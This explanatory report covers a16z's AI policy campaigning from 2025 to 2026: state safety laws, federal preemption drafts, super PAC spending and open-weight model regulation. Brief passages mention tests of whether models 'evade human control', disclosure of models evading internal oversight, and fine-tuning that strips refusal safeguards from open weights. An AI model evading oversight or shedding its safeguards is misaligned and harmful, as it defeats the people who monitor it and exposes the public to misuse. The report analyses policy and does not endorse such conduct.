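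New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like California's law, it covers large developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Perault and Ramaswamy had called that ban a bigger threat to startups than compliance costs.

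Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, acknowledged that SB 53 included some thoughtful allowances for startups, but he objected that it regulated AI development and encouraged states to take the lead in regulating a national market. The firm had opposed the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it, and the super PAC its founders fund later spent millions opposing one of the legislators who wrote it. Since both laws exempt nearly every startup, a16z's complaint about compliance costs is now much weaker. Its remaining objection is that states should not regulate how companies build models.

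### The firm's roadmap and the Obernolte-Trahan draft

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in late 2025, partly answers the complaint that preemption would leave a gap. It asks Congress to take the lead on model development and to confirm that states can regulate uses of AI and hear injury claims. It also proposes parental consent for users under 13, money for research and training, and shared computing power for startups.

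The roadmap's proposed national standard would require developers of powerful base models to disclose only who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its types of input and output, its languages and its licence terms. They would not have to disclose how they tested the model for danger. The roadmap also suggests that a federal office test whether models can help with biological or nuclear attacks or "evade human control", even though the firm's founder had compared AI to a toaster. But it would delay any duties on developers to address these risks until the tests had produced evidence. If Congress adopted the roadmap and overrode California's SB 53, the largest companies would have to publish less about safety than the state already requires.

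In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a fuller proposal with four colleagues. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment. California would lose its requirement that developers summarise their training data. Federal standards, which state attorneys general could enforce, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

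The draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. Violations could carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

This draft largely answers the Carnegie Endowment's objection because it pairs preemption with a federal rule. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. His objection is strongest if the technology changes faster than Congress can amend the law. The three-year limit reduces that danger, but AI could still change a lot in that time.

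The draft separates AI development from AI use, much as a16z had been urging since early 2025. This does not prove that a16z shaped the draft, and its safety duties go well beyond anything in the firm's roadmap.

### Leading the Future and the race against Alex Bores

While a16z's policy staff made these arguments, its founders helped fund a campaign to elect candidates who might accept them. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with backing from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) put the network's initial budget at $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to election filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million.

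The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, notes that the network copies the crypto network Fairshake, shares a strategist with it, and includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also supports candidates in both parties. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit. WYSU (2026) reported that the nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Anthropic barred it from using the money on elections, though such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First himself. Like a16z, Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI law.

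The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sataua reports that before the Democratic primary in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

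Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and supports a moratorium on data centres. Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, as saying it would not be "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. In its election-night statement, the network did not name Bores and stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails". Because the RAISE Act was already law, his defeat could serve the network mainly as a warning to other legislators.

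### The November results

Reports of a $250 million defeat for the technology industry combined AI money with crypto money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by 4 November. The side the industries funded had lost nine, with $74.7 million going to losing campaigns and $28.3 million to winning ones. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, which Sherrod Brown won despite that spending. According to White's tracker, AI super PACs, including both Leading the Future and Public First, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The crypto losses were still partly a16z's, since the firm and its executives also fund Fairshake, as Duong notes.

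Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to WIRED figures reported by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future's candidates did badly in closer races.

| Race | Candidate backed | Spending during the cycle | Result in November |
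|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million, with another pro-data-centre group | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

The first, second and fourth spending figures come from Sataua, and the third comes from White. White's count for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent used the support against her, nicknaming her "Data Center Darline".

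Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In Florida, Public First spent $857,000 on a candidate who lost to Moskowitz. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losers, but that nobody would know this from their public comments. A network can report a high success rate without changing any results by mostly backing favourites. Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

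A donation to a candidate who is certain to win cannot affect the election, but it may earn the winner's goodwill when Congress writes an AI law. Even a losing campaign can be useful if it makes other politicians afraid to sponsor AI bills. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that sending other politicians this warning was a major purpose of the super PACs, because one junior member of Congress would have little effect on regulation.

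The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of a16z's policies, because the advertisements seldom mentioned them. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups promised Democratic voters a fight against Trump, according to Fortune (2026). The losses are equally hard to interpret, since Republicans did badly in general and many voters were angry about data centres. It would be better evidence of influence if legislators dropped a bill or changed a vote after the network spent money. States have continued to legislate, which suggests that fear of the network has limits, although nobody knows how many bills legislators decided not to introduce.

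Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observes that members want heavier AI regulation but will have to get it past Trump's veto. A moratorium with nothing in return therefore looks very unlikely. A bargain like the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which offers federal safety duties in exchange for preemption, has a better chance. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible, but expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms. As of December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

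## 2025 to 2026: open models, Chinese competition and government restrictions

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. A week later Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and, because anyone could download it, "a profound gift to the world".

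Andreessen and Horowitz had already linked startups to national power in their 2024 agenda, but their firm had defended open models mainly by arguing that startups and academics could not afford to train their own. After DeepSeek, the firm could also argue that China would supply the world's open models if Americans did not.

This eased a tension in Andreessen's 2023 essay, in which he wanted open models to spread freely and America to beat China. Chinese companies gain little from an American company's published weights if they already publish better ones, but they would still gain from an American model better than any China has.

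Within ten days of R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and two House members soon proposed keeping DeepSeek off government devices. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on helping American developers. It argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan placed no restrictions on releasing weights and left that decision to developers. It also asked officials to improve access to computing power for startups and academics and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models, but it provided no new money.

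### The April 2026 paper

a16z published its fullest programme for open models on 28 April 2026. In it, Ramaswamy and Perault argue that whoever supplies the models on which other people build will shape the norms and incentives of AI systems worldwide. They say America leads in closed models and China in open ones, and they partly blame American politicians, whose talk of restrictions after ChatGPT's release probably pushed developers towards closed models. They name no developer that made this choice. Meta, the largest American publisher of open models at the time, kept releasing them throughout those years, and a company with a leading model has a simpler reason to keep it closed, which is that it can charge for access.

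They propose four ways to promote open models:

- Officials should keep expressing support in public, so that developers do not fear a later crackdown.
- Agencies should give open tools a fair chance when they buy software. They should not specify proprietary brands, and should compare the full cost of owning a product, including support and upgrades.
- Governments should publish the software they write themselves, as federal policy has encouraged since 2016.
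- Governments should fund open models and research, require grant recipients to publish data and results that are not sensitive, and provide shared computing power, partly through a new National AI Competitiveness Institute.

The last proposal is a change from 2023, when Andreessen wanted startups to receive no government assistance. Ramaswamy and Perault also cite California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, as a good example. CalCompute comes from SB 53, the safety law that a16z had criticised a few months earlier.

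Their rules for protecting open models begin with the firm's usual principle that law should punish harmful use. They add that developers of open models should not be liable when other people misuse their models, because the company that sells a product to the public is usually responsible for any harm. This makes sense for a startup that fine-tunes a model to summarise medical records, since patients know whom to sue. It works less well if a criminal downloads the weights and runs them on a private computer, because no company is selling a product and the victims may never find the criminal.

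Ramaswamy and Perault also want lawmakers to reject bans on open models, "bans in disguise" (rules that open developers cannot obey) and rules that burden open developers more than closed ones. They would keep open-source software's traditional exemption from export controls and extend it to AI. They would normally place any duty to disclose how a model was made on whoever originally trained it, since a company that modifies someone else's model may not have the information.

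### A licence the developer must revoke

Their best example of a disguised ban is a law that requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 contains such a rule. The act requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden labels into the images, video and audio their systems produce. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer add these labels, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

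The rule does not mention open source. A company that sells access to a closed image generator can obey it by ending the contract and closing the account. If the company had released the same generator under a standard open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, it could not revoke one person's right to use it, and that person's copy would keep working anyway. To be sure of complying, a company whose model is covered by the law would have to choose a different licence or keep the model closed.

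The argument is correct for strictly open-source models, but not for every open-weight model. Meta's Llama licence, for example, let Meta terminate the agreement with a user who broke its terms. Ramaswamy and Perault define "open" broadly enough to include such models, so the rule would exclude fewer open models than they suggest. Lawmakers could also avoid the problem by putting the duty on the person who removes the label.

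Other conflicts between rules and open models are harder to resolve by redrafting the rule. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a legislature might reasonably require its developer to keep control of it, and no open release could meet that requirement. A rule that is incompatible with open models may still be justified, depending on how dangerous the model is.

### The evidence on Chinese models and savings

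Ramaswamy and Perault support their warning about China by claiming that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The figure appears to come from Martin Casado, an a16z partner, who told The Economist in August 2025 that a startup pitching to the firm with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. This was his estimate for startups seeking investment, not a survey of developers. Casado later explained that only 20% to 30% of the startups used open models at all, which means 16% to 24% of all the startups used Chinese ones.

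They also write that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. The figure comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a company in which a16z is an investor. The study measured the text that passed through OpenRouter's service, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models. The data did not include conversations in ChatGPT, most large companies' use of models under direct contracts with model developers, or models that people run on their own machines. Chinese open models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's traffic over the whole year. Their share grew rapidly from about 1% in late 2024, but this growth was among developers who like to switch between models.

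The estimate that open models could have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025 comes from the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. They also used OpenRouter usage data, and looked for cases where customers paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated that switching in those cases would cut average prices by more than 70%, and extrapolated to the whole market to reach $24.8 billion. The estimate assumes that benchmark scores capture what customers want, but customers may also pay for reliability, support or legal protection. And since many of the best open models in 2025 were Chinese, some of the savings would have come from models that Ramaswamy and Perault want American ones to replace.

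On this evidence, Chinese companies were publishing many of the best open models and developers were adopting them quickly, but closed models still accounted for most AI use.

### Marginal risk and removable safeguards

The paper's argument that open models need no special restrictions relies on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that a model's openness adds to what closed models and other tools already allow. An open model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus adds little risk if a library book contains the same instructions, but it adds a great deal if the book lacks the crucial steps and a closed model would refuse to give them.

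In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied this marginal-risk test in a report on open-weight models and recommended against restricting them at that time. Ramaswamy and Perault report the recommendation correctly but omit that it was provisional. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and it wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. Ramaswamy and Perault ask future lawmakers to refrain from bans altogether. A government that took the marginal-risk test seriously could not promise that, because a later model might fail it.

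The test also has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. Each can say that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, but after ten such releases the total danger may be much greater.

Evidence since the NTIA report gives some support to both sides. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it complies. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, concluded that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove and that people can use such models where nobody monitors them. How much this matters depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested marginal risk directly by training the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The result favoured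 release, because the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models.

Developers may also be able to make safeguards harder to remove. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, although it could still use dangerous information in its prompt.

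Criminals and spies misuse closed models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. This supports a16z's point that keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. But Anthropic noticed the attacks, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the attackers had been running a downloaded model.

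In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models more generally, using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He calculated that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, trailed the best publicly available closed model by about three months, and that the best American open-weight model trailed it by about six. Open models therefore rarely introduce new capabilities, but they can let people use recent ones without anyone's supervision. The delay gives software companies a few months to fix the flaws that closed models have found. In biology a few months may help very little, since a vaccine can take much longer to develop and distribute.

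### The June 2026 order and Masnick's charge

The first severe federal restriction of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The models became available again on 1 July.

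Two days before the order, Amodei argued that the government should have legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But he asked for mandatory tests, and an export order that locks out American customers is a poor substitute for them.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about openness. Anthropic's customers lost a product overnight, which would not have happened to a business running an open-weight model on its own computers. But Anthropic could obey the order only because it had not released the weights. If the models had been open and truly dangerous, the government could not have withdrawn them.

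The order also embarrassed the founders of a16z, who had endorsed Trump as the better choice for startups. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick accused them of having cared about access and power all along. He cites their July 2024 podcast, in which Horowitz complained that President Biden had not met them and that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Andreessen described a three-hour dinner with Trump, at which they "confirmed" his promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

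The podcast shows that access mattered to Andreessen and Horowitz, but not that their policy arguments were a pretext. Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office, and his administration later endorsed open models and attacked state AI laws, so a16z got much of what it had hoped for. Masnick exaggerated when he claimed that Trump was "shutting down AI", since the administration's order covered only two models and ended two days after he wrote. He is more persuasive in arguing that the two men relied too heavily on a politician's assurance. Horowitz said Trump told them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China. A president who believes both has an obvious reason to restrict foreign access to the most powerful American models.

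### Kimi K3 and the July letter

In mid-July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, meaning that it was trained on the answers of Anthropic's models. A Moonshot executive denied this and credited the company's own design, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

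Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. The Commerce Department had considered adding several of them to its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

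Startups were among the first to object. On 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Trump and two senior officials on behalf of nearly 200 startups. The association warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight AI would put hundreds of American startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*.

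The association's name matches a16z's slogan, but the two have no known tie. a16z does back the American Innovators Network, which launched in April 2025 with the firm and Y Combinator among its partners, as Axios (2025) reported. Y Combinator also signed the association's letters, but it has its own "Little Tech" campaign. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* describes a conference Y Combinator held that same April, where the speakers included Lina Khan, the former antitrust enforcer. The letters are therefore not evidence of a16z's influence.

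a16z did sign a second letter, on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and the American Innovators Network. They argue that open weights let organisations use advanced models without paying the highest prices, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules that leave ordinary distillation alone.

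The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They admit this more frankly than a16z's April paper, in which Ramaswamy and Perault described many of the risks as speculative. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

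Many of the signatories had money at stake. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. 吕 argued that restrictions would make a16z's startups more expensive to build and harder to sell, since most cannot afford to train a large model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell closed models, did not sign on the first day, but Google and OpenAI had joined by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

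### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop terrorists from using them. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI for its own army and police, which it could do without publishing anything. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

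He also wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as intended. The less capable models that startups and academics build would be exempt. He disputes the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case.

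This proposal formally treats open and closed models alike, but it could affect them differently. If a closed model fails a biology test, its developer can add filters and monitor its users. The developer of an open model has to assume that someone will remove the filters, and may be unable to release the model at all. That could be a ban in disguise under a16z's definition. Amodei could reply that the outcome is unequal because the risk is unequal, and that testing would show this, whereas the letter assumes the answer.

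A better objection is that until China takes part in testing, an American mandate could keep American open models off the market while developers everywhere continue to download Chinese ones, which is the result a16z most wants to avoid. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks Beijing might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm China too.

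David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, mocked Amodei's position as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### Policy since August 2026

On 4 August the White House told the leading AI companies how it would review powerful models before release. American open-weight models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The review is voluntary and applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials may include an open model later if its capabilities increase sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Hess noted in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the rules.

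The exemption gives a16z more than equal treatment, and it came eleven days after the July letter. But the letter had many powerful signatories, and the administration had favoured open models since its 2025 plan, so the firm's effect is impossible to isolate.

Federal support has been less than a16z asked for in April. The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security included crypto but not open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

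American companies can still legally use Chinese models. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List over distillation but was limiting use of the models through procurement bans. Zhou added that Anthropic and other companies were trying to block distillation by technical means. California's SB 53 also covers open models but does not stop anyone from releasing them.

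No federal rule now stops an American company from publishing a model's weights. The August exemption makes sense if open models are too weak to need a review. But if Epoch AI's estimate holds, an open model will match the hacking ability of a newly reviewed closed model within about seven months, and its developer can publish it without a federal test.
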